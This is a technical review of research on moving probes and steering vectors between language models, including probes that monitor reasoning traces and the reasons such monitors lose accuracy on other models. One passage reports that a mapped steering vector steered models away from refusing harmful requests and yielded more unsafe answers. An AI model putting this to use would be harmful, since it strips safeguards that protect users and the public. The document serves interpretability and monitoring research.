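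Suppose model B's states are the same as model A's except that the first entry is ten times as large. A probe with weights (1, 1) on A must have weights (0.1, 1) on B to give the same scores, but a steering vector (1, 1) on A becomes (10, 1) on B. The two directions are identical on A and about 79° apart on B. If B's states were instead a pure rotation of A's, the probe weights and the steering vector would change in the same way.

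When Sadeghi and Becker moved probes into Gemma with the probe rule, the probes kept 86–91% of the advantage over chance that Gemma's own probes had. With the steering rule, they kept between −10% and 17%, where a negative figure means worse than chance. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) use the equivalent of the probe rule to move the part of a sparse autoencoder that detects features, and the steering rule for the part that writes them back.

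### Fitting the map

To fit M, researchers run both models on the same texts and look for the translation with the smallest squared error. Sadeghi and Becker used ridge regression, which minimises

Σ ‖h_A − M h_B − c‖² + α‖M‖²

The first term adds up the squared errors over all the texts. The second penalises large entries in M to help prevent overfitting, which is a risk because M has 16 million entries when each model's states have 4,000. They fitted each map on 12,800 Wikipedia passages and chose the penalty strength, α, using another 3,200.

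This procedure uses no labels, so the map can't learn the probe's task from them. But the map may lose information that the probe needs, because the fit depends most on the directions in which hidden states vary a lot, and the variation the probe relies on may be small.

Suppose A's hidden states are (100, 0, s), where s is +5 for true cases and −5 for false ones, and the probe reads the third entry. A map that always returns (100, 0, 0) has a cosine similarity to the true state of

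100 / √(100² + 5²) ≈ 0.999

The map then looks almost perfect but has lost the information the probe uses, so the probe scores every case zero and its AUROC is 0.5.

R², the share of variance that the map explains, can be high even when the probe fails. It would reveal this failure, because s is the only entry that varies and the map explains none of that variation. But suppose the second entry also varies between +50 and −50, independently of the label, and the map reproduces it exactly. The map then explains 2,500 of the 2,525 units of variance, for an R² of 0.99, while the probe still performs at chance.

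Something similar happens in real models. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) averaged the hidden states for individual words and found cosine similarities of about 1.000 between almost any two words, even randomly chosen ones. A single early token had activations so large that they dominated the averages, so the analysis had to leave it out.

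A map can also be poor on average but accurate in the one direction that a linear probe uses. If e is the translation error for some text, the error in the probe's score is only w·e. Measures of overall fit therefore can't replace testing the mapped probe on labelled cases from B and comparing it with a retrained probe to see how well it could have done.

Even with a perfect map, the probe could be wrong about a reasoning trace. The map is fitted to reproduce the hidden state that A would have on the same text, so the probe would estimate what A would do next. Suppose B is halfway through a trace and favours option C, but A, given the same text, would favour D. A's probe would then predict D, although the developer wants to know B's answer. This problem doesn't arise for a property of the text itself, such as whether a review is positive. For a model's own answer or chance of success, the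 most informative test cases are those where A and B differ.

### How well mapped probes have worked

Researchers have tried mapping a probe for the importance of reasoning steps from one model to another, but most of the evidence on mapping comes from other tasks. Sadeghi and Becker moved probes between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B in all six directions. Some probes separated true from false answers to questions, and others separated positive from negative reviews. Probes used on the same model they were trained on had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98.

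The mapped probes kept 81–91% of the advantage over chance, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.87 to 0.94. These figures understate the loss because AUROC changes little near its maximum. On the d′ scale of class separation, the mapped probes kept 65–79%, which is still a good result because they used no labels from the second model.

The maps' R² was 0.48 to 0.70 on new Wikipedia text. On the questions and reviews it was only 0.13 to 0.47, so the maps captured less than half of the variation in the hidden states there, yet they kept most of the probes' signal.

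A third test comes closer to predicting success. Sadeghi and Becker sampled six answers from each model to each of 4,000 trivia questions, and the models could say "I don't know". They trained probes on the end of the prompt to detect questions with no right answer among the six. The mapped probes kept 89–96% of the advantage over chance. But abstentions made up 68–92% of the cases with no right answer, so the probes mostly predicted whether a model would decline to answer. The three models also partly agreed on which questions they couldn't answer (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.56 to 0.65), so a probe that detected only obscure questions could do well on all three.

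Chen and colleagues transferred probes between models in the same family. They trained a probe on Pythia-70m, a very small model, and applied it to translated hidden states from Pythia-160m. Its average accuracy over eight classification datasets was about the same as that of a probe trained on Pythia-160m itself. This was an easier test because the two models come from the same developer and learned from the same data.

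### Mapping many layers at once

These maps connect one layer of A with one layer of B, and researchers have to choose both layers. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) introduced MATCHA, which learns how the layers correspond. To reconstruct one layer of A, MATCHA takes a weighted average of all of B's layers, for example 20% of layer 9, 50% of layer 10 and 30% of layer 11. An attention mechanism computes the weights for each input. A small network shared by all layers then translates the average into A's space.

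MATCHA, which translates one model's hidden states into another's, was trained on about 1,000 prompts for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Among the test prompts, the real hidden state closest to each translated one belonged to the right prompt 81–85% of the time, compared with 69–76% for the best alternative. Each layer typically drew on several adjacent layers in the other model, and restricting it to a single layer made the translations worse.

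They then moved linear probes that detect hallucinations on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The AUROC depended on how many layers the new model had compared with the model the probe came from:

| Layers in the new model | MATCHA | Best alternative | Linear regression at the same relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 0.683 | 0.647 | 0.589 |
| More | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.605 |
| Fewer | 0.693 | 0.664 | 0.601 |

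MATCHA did best in all three groups, but for new models with more layers its lead was smaller than the variation between training runs. The plain linear regression may have done badly partly because it was trained on only about 1,000 prompts, fewer than the number of entries in a hidden state. An AUROC of 0.69 is too low for most practical uses. Whether it reflects most of the available signal or only part of it depends on how well a probe trained directly on the new model would do. Some of the signal may also come from the difficulty of the questions.

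MATCHA reads only the last token of each prompt, so a map fitted on those tokens may not work well for translating tokens from the middle of a reasoning trace.

### Moving interventions between models

Much of the research on transfer concerns steering, which is a different test because a mapped steering vector has to change B's behaviour, whereas a mapped probe only has to find information in B. The change in behaviour also depends on how B's later layers respond.

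In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, mapped steering vectors had 44–93% of the effect of the model's own vectors. In 11 of 12 comparisons, or 9 of 12 on the d′ scale, this was smaller than the share of performance that the probes kept. The comparison is rough because a steering effect and an AUROC measure different things, and the 12 comparisons come from only three models.

They also found that the best direction for reading a concept is usually not the best for steering, even within one model. For truthfulness, a direction that was nearly the best for probing had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference between the average true and false states. Both methods changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In Gemma, the difference in averages steered the model well but was barely better than chance as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60. So if a steering vector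 transfers to another model, that is weak evidence that a probe for the same concept would transfer.

Chen and colleagues took vectors that change the language of Gemma-2-2B's responses and transferred them to Gemma-2-9B. The vectors worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others. Sudakov and colleagues steered models away from refusing harmful requests. They translated model B's hidden state into model A's space, applied A's steering vector, and translated the resulting change back. On three sets of harmful requests, this produced more unsafe answers than the other mapping methods, so the technique could also help people remove a model's safeguards.

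Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, map between a single pair of layers. According to Sudakov and colleagues, Oozeer's team tests the map by replacing the second model's hidden state with the translated one and measuring how much the next-token probabilities change. This is a better check than cosine similarity because it detects errors that affect the model's predictions. It could still miss the loss of a signal that a probe uses if that signal has little effect on the next token.

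Cárdenas Piepereit found that a good translation of one model's internal states into another's may have no effect on what a model writes. The study used a neural network to translate middle-layer states between Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. For three pairs of these models, the network identified the right question among 20 candidates 45–50% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. It did no better than guessing for FLAN-T5, whose encoder lets each token attend to later ones.

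The next experiment put a translated state into the second model at the end of the prompt "Answer:" and checked which of the 20 questions the new text most resembled:

| Source and target | Right question's state | Wrong question's state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Only the first pair showed an effect (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple tests), and this is uncertain. The 23.3% success rate is 7 of 30 trials, but these covered only ten questions, run three times each, so the seven successes could come from as few as three questions. The text was also only loosely related to the question. For example, a state from "What is the square of 9?" led Phi-3-mini to write about the area of a triangle. The failures on Mistral don't rule out a mapped probe, which would only have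 to read the translated state.

### Do models converge on the same representations?

A map can work only if the two models represent enough of the same information. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large models trained on broad data converge on a shared statistical model of the world, largely regardless of their design. One reason they give is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so the representations of more capable models should differ less. If they are right, mapped probes should work better as models improve.

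Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, make a more specific claim. They propose that a linear map plus a constant can approximately translate hidden states between models that share a tokeniser and training data. In their account, a text activates features from a common set, and the active features add up to a vector u in a large shared space. Each model keeps its own projection of this vector:

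h_A = P_Aᵀu + b_A and h_B = P_Bᵀu + b_B

To translate from B to A, we recover u from B's state and apply A's projection:

h_A = P_Aᵀ(P_Bᵀ)⁺(h_B − b_B) + b_A

The superscript plus marks the pseudoinverse, which reverses a projection as far as possible.

The weak point is recovering u, because each projection can lose information. Bello and colleagues assume that the shared space has more dimensions than either model's. Suppose u has three entries, A keeps the first two and B keeps the last two. A map from B to A can recover the second entry but can only estimate the first from any correlation with the entries B keeps. A probe trained on A will transfer to B if it reads the second entry, but will fail if it reads the first, unless the entries are correlated. So even if the account is right, some probes may transfer well and others badly between the same two models.

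Bello and colleagues report that the features sparse autoencoders found in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B were closer to a linear match than random features would be. They also steered larger models with vectors from smaller ones in the same family, for example to make Gemma-2-9B write about dogs.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea by starting a computation in one model and finishing it in another. When the smaller model started and the larger one finished, a pair of GPT-2 models had an error in predicting the next token 11% higher than the larger model running alone. The increase was 27% for Pythia and 39% for Gemma-2. Translating the smaller model's states into the larger model's space and back raised the error by less than 1%. The second result is only limited evidence that the models work similarly, because a linear map into a larger space can be reversible even if the larger model uses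 that space differently.

The success of Sadeghi and Becker's mapped probes is better evidence of convergence, because their models come from three developers and don't meet Bello and colleagues' conditions. But an R² of 0.48 to 0.70 on ordinary text leaves 30% to 52% of the variation unexplained. The models may represent the rest differently, or a linear map may be too simple to capture the relationship.

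How similar two models appear can also depend on the measure used. Cárdenas Piepereit compared Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 before and after training. By centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, the untrained models were far more similar (0.81–0.82) than the trained ones (0.013–0.015), apparently because a few very large activations distorted the comparison. A second measure, based on whether the same items are nearest neighbours in both models, gave the expected result of higher similarity after training (0.18–0.30) than before (0.05–0.06). Some of the similarity therefore comes from training, but the trained models are still far from fully alike.

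Another objection is that models may have learned the same patterns of word use without converging on a deeper representation of the world. Cárdenas Piepereit tested this with pairs of related words and pairs of synonyms. Related words were closer together than chance at every layer tested in Qwen2 and Mistral, and at some layers in FLAN-T5. Synonyms were closer than chance at every layer only in Mistral. This fits the objection, although 12 pairs of each kind are too few to settle it. Shared patterns of word use may be enough to move a probe to a new model, as long as that model learned from similar text.

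The most serious objection for reasoning traces is that models with similar knowledge may still behave differently. The evidence for convergence mostly concerns what a text is about, whether a claim is true, or what word comes next. Models learn much of this from large collections of text that overlap between developers. When a model backtracks, how long it checks an answer and when it stops depend more on its later training for reasoning, which differs between developers. Two models could represent the content of a half-finished solution in similar ways and still differ in whether they are about to correct it.

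## What happened when reasoning-trace probes were tested on other models?

Researchers have built working probes for several families of reasoning model, but a probe with fixed weights has often lost much of its accuracy on another family's traces. The most direct evidence comes from Nikankin and colleagues, who tested both second-reader and mapped probes on the same five models. The second-reader probes were as accurate as probes on the model that wrote the trace. The mapped probes were between 50% and 70% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

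### Models covered by retrained probes

Most studies train a separate probe for each model. This table lists the families they cover, counting each distilled model under its base model's family:

| Study | What the probe predicts | Model families |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether an intermediate answer is right | Llama, Qwen |
| Boppana and colleagues | The final choice | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss, Qwen |
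| Nikankin and colleagues | Whether a step is important | gpt-oss, OLMo, Qwen |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Whether the model will call a tool | GLM, gpt-oss, Qwen |
| Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues | Progress through the trace | Qwen |
| Afzal and colleagues | Whether the run will succeed | Llama, Mistral |
| Mehrafarin and Konstas | Whether a copied state gives the right answer | Llama, Qwen |

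There is little evidence that probes can predict any one label in most reasoning models, because no study in the table covers more than three model families and each predicts something different. Qwen appears in six of the seven rows, and many of the Qwen and Llama models were trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The last two rows cover only ordinary instruction-following models.

### When a step counts as important

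Nikankin and colleagues call a reasoning step important if the model needs it to reach the correct answer. They look for the shortest version of a trace that still leads the model to that answer, and test each candidate with two measures.

Sufficiency is the share of forced answers that are correct. To force an answer, the researchers add a phrase such as "So the answer is" to the shortened trace. They then sample five completions and require at least four to be correct.

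A trace that contained only the answer would pass this test, although the model would rarely write such a trace for a hard problem. Attainability rules it out by measuring how natural the shortened trace is for the model. It uses perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the text:

attainability = 1 − (P_short − P_full) / (P_answer − P_full)

Here P_short is the perplexity of the shortened trace, P_full that of the full trace, and P_answer that of giving the answer straight away. If P_full is 2 and P_answer is 50, a shortened trace with a perplexity of 8 has an attainability of 1 − 6/48 = 0.875, which passes the threshold of 0.8. With a perplexity of 14, its attainability would be 1 − 12/48 = 0.75, and it would fail.

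Trying every combination of steps would take far too long, so Nikankin and colleagues use a shortcut. They first drop sentences that give away the answer on their own, along with everything after the point where the model can already answer. They then use gradients to estimate how much a small change to one step would alter the token probabilities in each later step. They label steps with little direct or indirect influence on the end of the trace "removable". Finally, they try deleting the remaining steps one at a time, starting with the least influential, and label those they can't delete "important".

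In the invented trace about the $80 price, "The raised price is 80 × 1.25 = 100" would probably be labeled important, because the answer depends on that number. The mistaken sentence about a net rise of 5% would probably be labeled removable. The sentence that ends "so the answer is $80" would get no label, because it states the answer.

The labels are noisy. If a shortened trace leads to the right answer 80% of the time, it will fail the four-out-of-five test about 26% of the time, so a step could get a different label on another run. Some also look odd. In one of gpt-oss-20b's traces, "Let's compute vectors" counted as important, although it contains no result. Deleting a sentence like this may make the rest of the trace less natural, which would lower attainability without stopping the model from reaching the answer.

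The five models were gpt-oss-20b, OLMo-3-7B-Think and the R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They solved problems from HARP and MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. On HARP, traces averaged 96 to 191 steps, depending on the model. Of the steps up to the point where the model could answer, 20–25% were important.

The researchers also discarded any problem whose trace no longer worked after they removed the sentences that give away the answer. All the filtering left 2,430 of 5,280 HARP problems for gpt-oss-20b and 726 of 4,886 for the smallest model.

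### Finding important steps within one model

The probe's accuracy on equal numbers of important and removable steps was 80.0–82.5% for HARP and 80.5–83.8% for MATH-500. Probes trained on random labels were about 50% accurate.

The labels come partly from gradients inside the model, so the probe might have learned to predict the gradients instead of the effect of removing a step. Nikankin and colleagues checked this by making new labels by deleting steps in random order. Probes trained on these labels were 79.6–82.6% accurate on HARP and 74.9–80.1% on MATH-500, so most of the signal doesn't depend on the gradients.

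The probe's accuracy depends heavily on the earlier part of the trace. On HARP, it fell to between 56.7% and 72.7% when the model read each step without the question or the preceding steps.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a text monitor, was at most 60% accurate. It had more text than the probe because it could read the whole trace, including the steps after the one it was judging. But it got no labelled examples, and it was told to judge whether later steps logically depended on that step. The labels were instead based on what the model needed in an experiment.

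The steps Gemini chose to delete also point to this mismatch. For every model on both datasets, its choices left longer traces than deleting steps in random order. Gemini's low accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the text lacks the information. Small text classifiers trained on the labels did better than Gemini but worse than the probe. One of these, a fine-tuned ModernBERT, improved when it could also read the earlier steps.

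### Reading another model's trace

Nikankin and colleagues wanted a stronger reader than ModernBERT, so they used the reasoning models themselves. For every pair of models, they trained a probe on one model as it read the other's traces. These probes were about as accurate as probes on the model that wrote the traces.

They also report that the two probes usually classified a step the same way. If both are 80% accurate and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of steps. Agreement above 68% means that they tend to make errors on the same steps, but noisy labels could also cause this, because two good probes will both appear to get a mislabeled step wrong.

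As a control, the researchers replaced the second model with one that had random weights. Its probe was less accurate than the second model's but still better than guessing. Any overlap between the training and test problems would have helped both probes equally, so overlap probably doesn't explain the whole result.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that importance is a fairly universal concept across models. A simpler explanation is that any capable reader can tell from the text which steps are important. If only one sentence states an intermediate result, anyone who uses the trace to find the answer will need that sentence. The second model has the same question and text, so it can work this out for itself. Its success therefore doesn't show that the first model had identified the important steps as it wrote them.

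*Masked by Consensus* (2026) supports this explanation for mathematics. The paper compares probes trained to predict whether a model will answer correctly, using either that model's own hidden states or those of other models. The two can look equally good because the models tend to get the same questions right. On questions that some models got right and others got wrong, the model's own states were more informative for factual tasks but had no consistent advantage for mathematics. On one set of school-level math problems, the other models' states were usually more informative.

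Both datasets in the test of important steps are mathematical. Second-reader probes might do worse on factual questions, where a model's hidden states seem to contain information about its own knowledge that an outside reader can't recover.

### What another model can get from the text

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, measured how useful a trace is to another model. Three stronger reasoning models wrote traces, and four weaker models read them before answering the same problems. Without a trace, the weaker models solved 16–46% of the AIME problems, compared with 70–84% for the stronger ones. With a complete trace, the remaining gap averaged 0.2 percentage points on AIME, 0.5 on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro and 3.6 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles with many-part answers.

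They also cut each trace into tenths to see when it became useful. On AIME, when the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the trace had stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before the trace stated the answer. These figures cover problems that the stronger model solved and the weaker one got right at some point. The test for a stated answer looked for the right number anywhere in the trace, so it may have counted unrelated uses of that number. If so, 94.5% is too high and 88.1% is too low.

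Results differed on the other benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of the first correct forced answers came before the trace had stated the answer, probably because the weaker models already knew some of the material. On ZebraLogic, the trace had given an average of 83% of the answer's parts when a forced answer was first correct, but 38% was enough when the weaker model could continue reasoning.

A second-reader probe doesn't let the second model continue the reasoning, so using one is closer to forcing that model to answer immediately. When used to predict the final answer on AIME problems, the probe may succeed only when the trace states that answer. On knowledge questions, its predictions may depend largely on what the second model learned in training.

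Cheng and colleagues also used agreement between the weaker models as a signal to stop the stronger model early. This method doesn't need hidden states or an answer key, but it requires running several extra models.

A text classifier requires fewer resources. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) uses one that needs only the text a model generates. It assigns each paragraph one of 13 types, such as restating the problem, recalling a definition or verifying a result. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to draw up these types from 100 traces by R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B.

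They found that models shift from building an answer to evaluating it after they first reach the right one, on average about a third of the way through the trace. To detect this, they calculate a running ratio:

R = constructive steps / (constructive steps + evaluative steps)

Constructive steps restate the problem or recall a definition, and evaluative steps verify a result or give a final conclusion. Other types of steps don't count. The system stops the model when R falls far enough.

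In the invented trace, paragraph 1 restates the problem, so R starts at 1. If the classifier counts paragraph 3, which begins with "Wait", as verification, R falls to 0.5. Paragraph 5 lowers it to 0.33. A threshold of 0.4 would let the model finish, but a threshold of 0.6 would stop it at paragraph 3, when its last written answer was $84.

Belkhiter and colleagues tested the method on six open reasoning models. It cut token use by 20–50% at similar accuracy on standard benchmarks, though harder problems required a more conservative threshold. Belkhiter and colleagues used the same constructive and evaluative types across the models they analysed. The classifier takes ordinary text, so its input doesn't need to be converted from one model to another.

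It could still fail on a model that words its steps differently. A step's type also doesn't show whether the model needs that step. Nikankin and colleagues found only weak correlations between their probe's predictions and surface features such as a step's length, position or phrases that signal verification. A regression on all these features did much worse than the probe.

### Moving the probe itself

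For the mapped probes, Nikankin and colleagues fitted each map on two models' hidden states for the same reasoning steps. They averaged the states over each step and used only the second-to-last layer, where a probe did almost as well as one that used all layers.

This table gives accuracy on HARP in percent. Each column is one model's probe, and each row is the model whose traces and hidden states the probe read. Sizes refer to the R1-Distill-Qwen models.

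| States from | gpt-oss-20b probe | 1.5B probe | 7B probe | 14B probe | OLMo probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.3 | 58.5 | 61.6 | 59.6 | 53.9 |
| 1.5B | 50.1 | 78.2 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 63.0 |
| 7B | 53.0 | 67.8 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 62.5 |
| 14B | 55.2 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 81.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo | 50.3 | 64.1 | 66.4 | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The probes were 76.6–81.3% accurate on the models they were trained on. Accuracy fell to 67.8–68.8% when probes trained on one distilled model were tested on another, and to 50.1–66.5% when they were tested on a model from a different family. Results on MATH-500 followed a similar pattern.

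Accuracy depended more on whether gpt-oss-20b was involved than on model family. Probes transferred between OLMo and the distilled models averaged 64% accuracy, not far below the 68% average among the distilled models. Pairs that included gpt-oss-20b averaged only 55%, and the probe trained on gpt-oss-20b never exceeded 55.2% on another model.

The distilled models share a teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and a base family, Qwen, and either could explain their slightly better results. R1-Distill-Llama-8B has the same teacher but a different base, so including it would have helped separate the two explanations.

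### Why the mapped probes lost accuracy

The models may encode importance differently, or, as Nikankin and colleagues also suggest, the linear map may fail to recover the directions that the probe uses. The maps reached an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98 on new steps, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation, because a map can reach 0.999 and still lose the probe's entire signal.

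The quality of the map between two models can greatly affect how well a probe transfers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) moved probes for five properties of a text, such as toxicity and sentiment, from Qwen-2.5-7B to other models. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, fitting the map on 76,000 rows of data instead of about 5,000 raised the average AUROC from 0.763 to 0.873. Transfer to other model families varied widely by property, with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.97 on Mistral-7B.

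Too little data probably isn't the main problem for the importance probes. The reported averages imply roughly 40,000 to 150,000 steps per model, if the researchers used every step up to the point where the model could answer. But those steps came from as few as 726 problems, so they were less varied than their number suggests.

The choice of layer may matter more. The second-to-last layer is close to the output, where hidden states are mostly used to choose the next token from the model's own vocabulary. Sudakov and colleagues got better translations when they combined several layers.

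The probe trained on gpt-oss-20b's traces classified steps written by other models, so the test also changed the text. In the published examples, gpt-oss-20b writes terse notes such as "So include." The traces from OLMo and the 7-billion-parameter distilled model begin with "Okay, so" and use full, conversational sentences. This fits the table, where OLMo's results are closer to those of the distilled models than to gpt-oss-20b's.

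The researchers don't report a simple control that would separate the effect of the text from that of the map. They could feed OLMo's traces to gpt-oss-20b and apply gpt-oss-20b's probe directly, without the map. If accuracy fell just as far, the map could not be the cause.

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) show that a change of format can greatly weaken a probe even within one model. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps, and trained a classifier on hidden states from late in the solution to predict whether the answer would be right. Its AUROC was 0.87, but fell to 0.60 when the same model solved GSM8K problems without a required format.

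A shifted threshold could also explain accuracies near 50%. Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on its own model, and its scores for important and removable steps follow bell curves of equal width. Its AUROC is then about 0.88. If translation raises every score by two standard deviations, the probe will classify nearly every step as important, and its accuracy will fall to 56%. The AUROC will still be 0.88 because the order of the steps doesn't change. A shift of about 1.1 standard deviations would reduce accuracy to the 68% found among the distilled models.

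Nikankin and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results can't show whether this happened. They describe the map as a matrix with no constant term, so an overall offset could remain in the translated states.

The drop in accuracy has many possible causes, so it is weak evidence that the models encode importance differently. It is better evidence that a developer can't rely on a simple map and the old threshold to reuse this kind of probe.

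### Other probes with fixed weights

Sun and colleagues also transferred probes between models without any map. They trained probes on the base, chat and R1-distilled versions of Llama 3.1 8B to identify which numbered step the model was about to begin. When they used the best layer for each comparison, accuracy was above 90% for nearly all pairs of versions.

This is a much easier test, because the models share a common ancestor, like those Tsatsos studied. A reader can also get the step number by counting the steps in the text. Sun and colleagues did not test their classifier for correct answers across models.

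Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, did move a probe for correctness, and across families. Instead of fitting a map, they had every model read the same 300 reference problems, called anchors. They joined the hidden states from all layers into one long vector and described each new case by its angle to each anchor:

angle(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

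In two dimensions, the state (2, 1) is about 27° from an anchor at (1, 0) and 63° from one at (0, 1). These angles don't change if another model has the same states and anchors rotated by 90°. Each state is described by 300 angles, whatever the model's size, so the same probe weights can be applied to every model. The method can still fail if the second model stretches some directions more than others, because that changes the angles.

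They trained probes on four instruction-following models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. After a model had written 128 tokens of a solution to a MATH problem, the probe predicted whether the solution would end in the right answer:

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe on the same model | 0.779 |
| Angle probe on the same model | 0.818 |
| Angle probe from another model, average | 0.752 |
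| Angle probe from a selected model | 0.780 |

Probes were selected by how well they transferred among the other source models, so selection required no labels from the new model. The selected probes performed as well as ordinary probes trained directly on the new model. This is the best result so far for transferring a probe that predicts, partway through a solution, whether it will succeed. Some of this result may be due to problem difficulty, though, since models tend to struggle with the same problems.

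Bakker and Louizos also found that a probe may not transfer well to a new model even if a probe trained on that model is strong. On exam questions, where the probe had to identify the correct option, a probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter one, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe. The larger model's probe was near chance on the smaller model, although the smaller model's own probe reached 0.682. Performance dropped more after transfer when the researchers allowed only 10% false alarms, which is closer to how a monitor would operate.

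The MATH probes barely beat chance on gpt-oss-20b, a model not used to develop the method. Their AUROC was 0.524 to 0.531, while probes trained on gpt-oss-20b itself reached about 0.785. Recalibrating the probes could not have fixed this. Probes for the correct option on exam questions scored 0.944 on gpt-oss-20b, so transfer to this model does not always fail.

Bakker and Louizos suggest that the cause may be gpt-oss-20b's mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. gpt-oss-20b was also the only reasoning model in the MATH test, so it wrote a reasoning trace first while the other models started directly on a solution. At 128 tokens, it may still be interpreting the problem when the others are well into their calculations.
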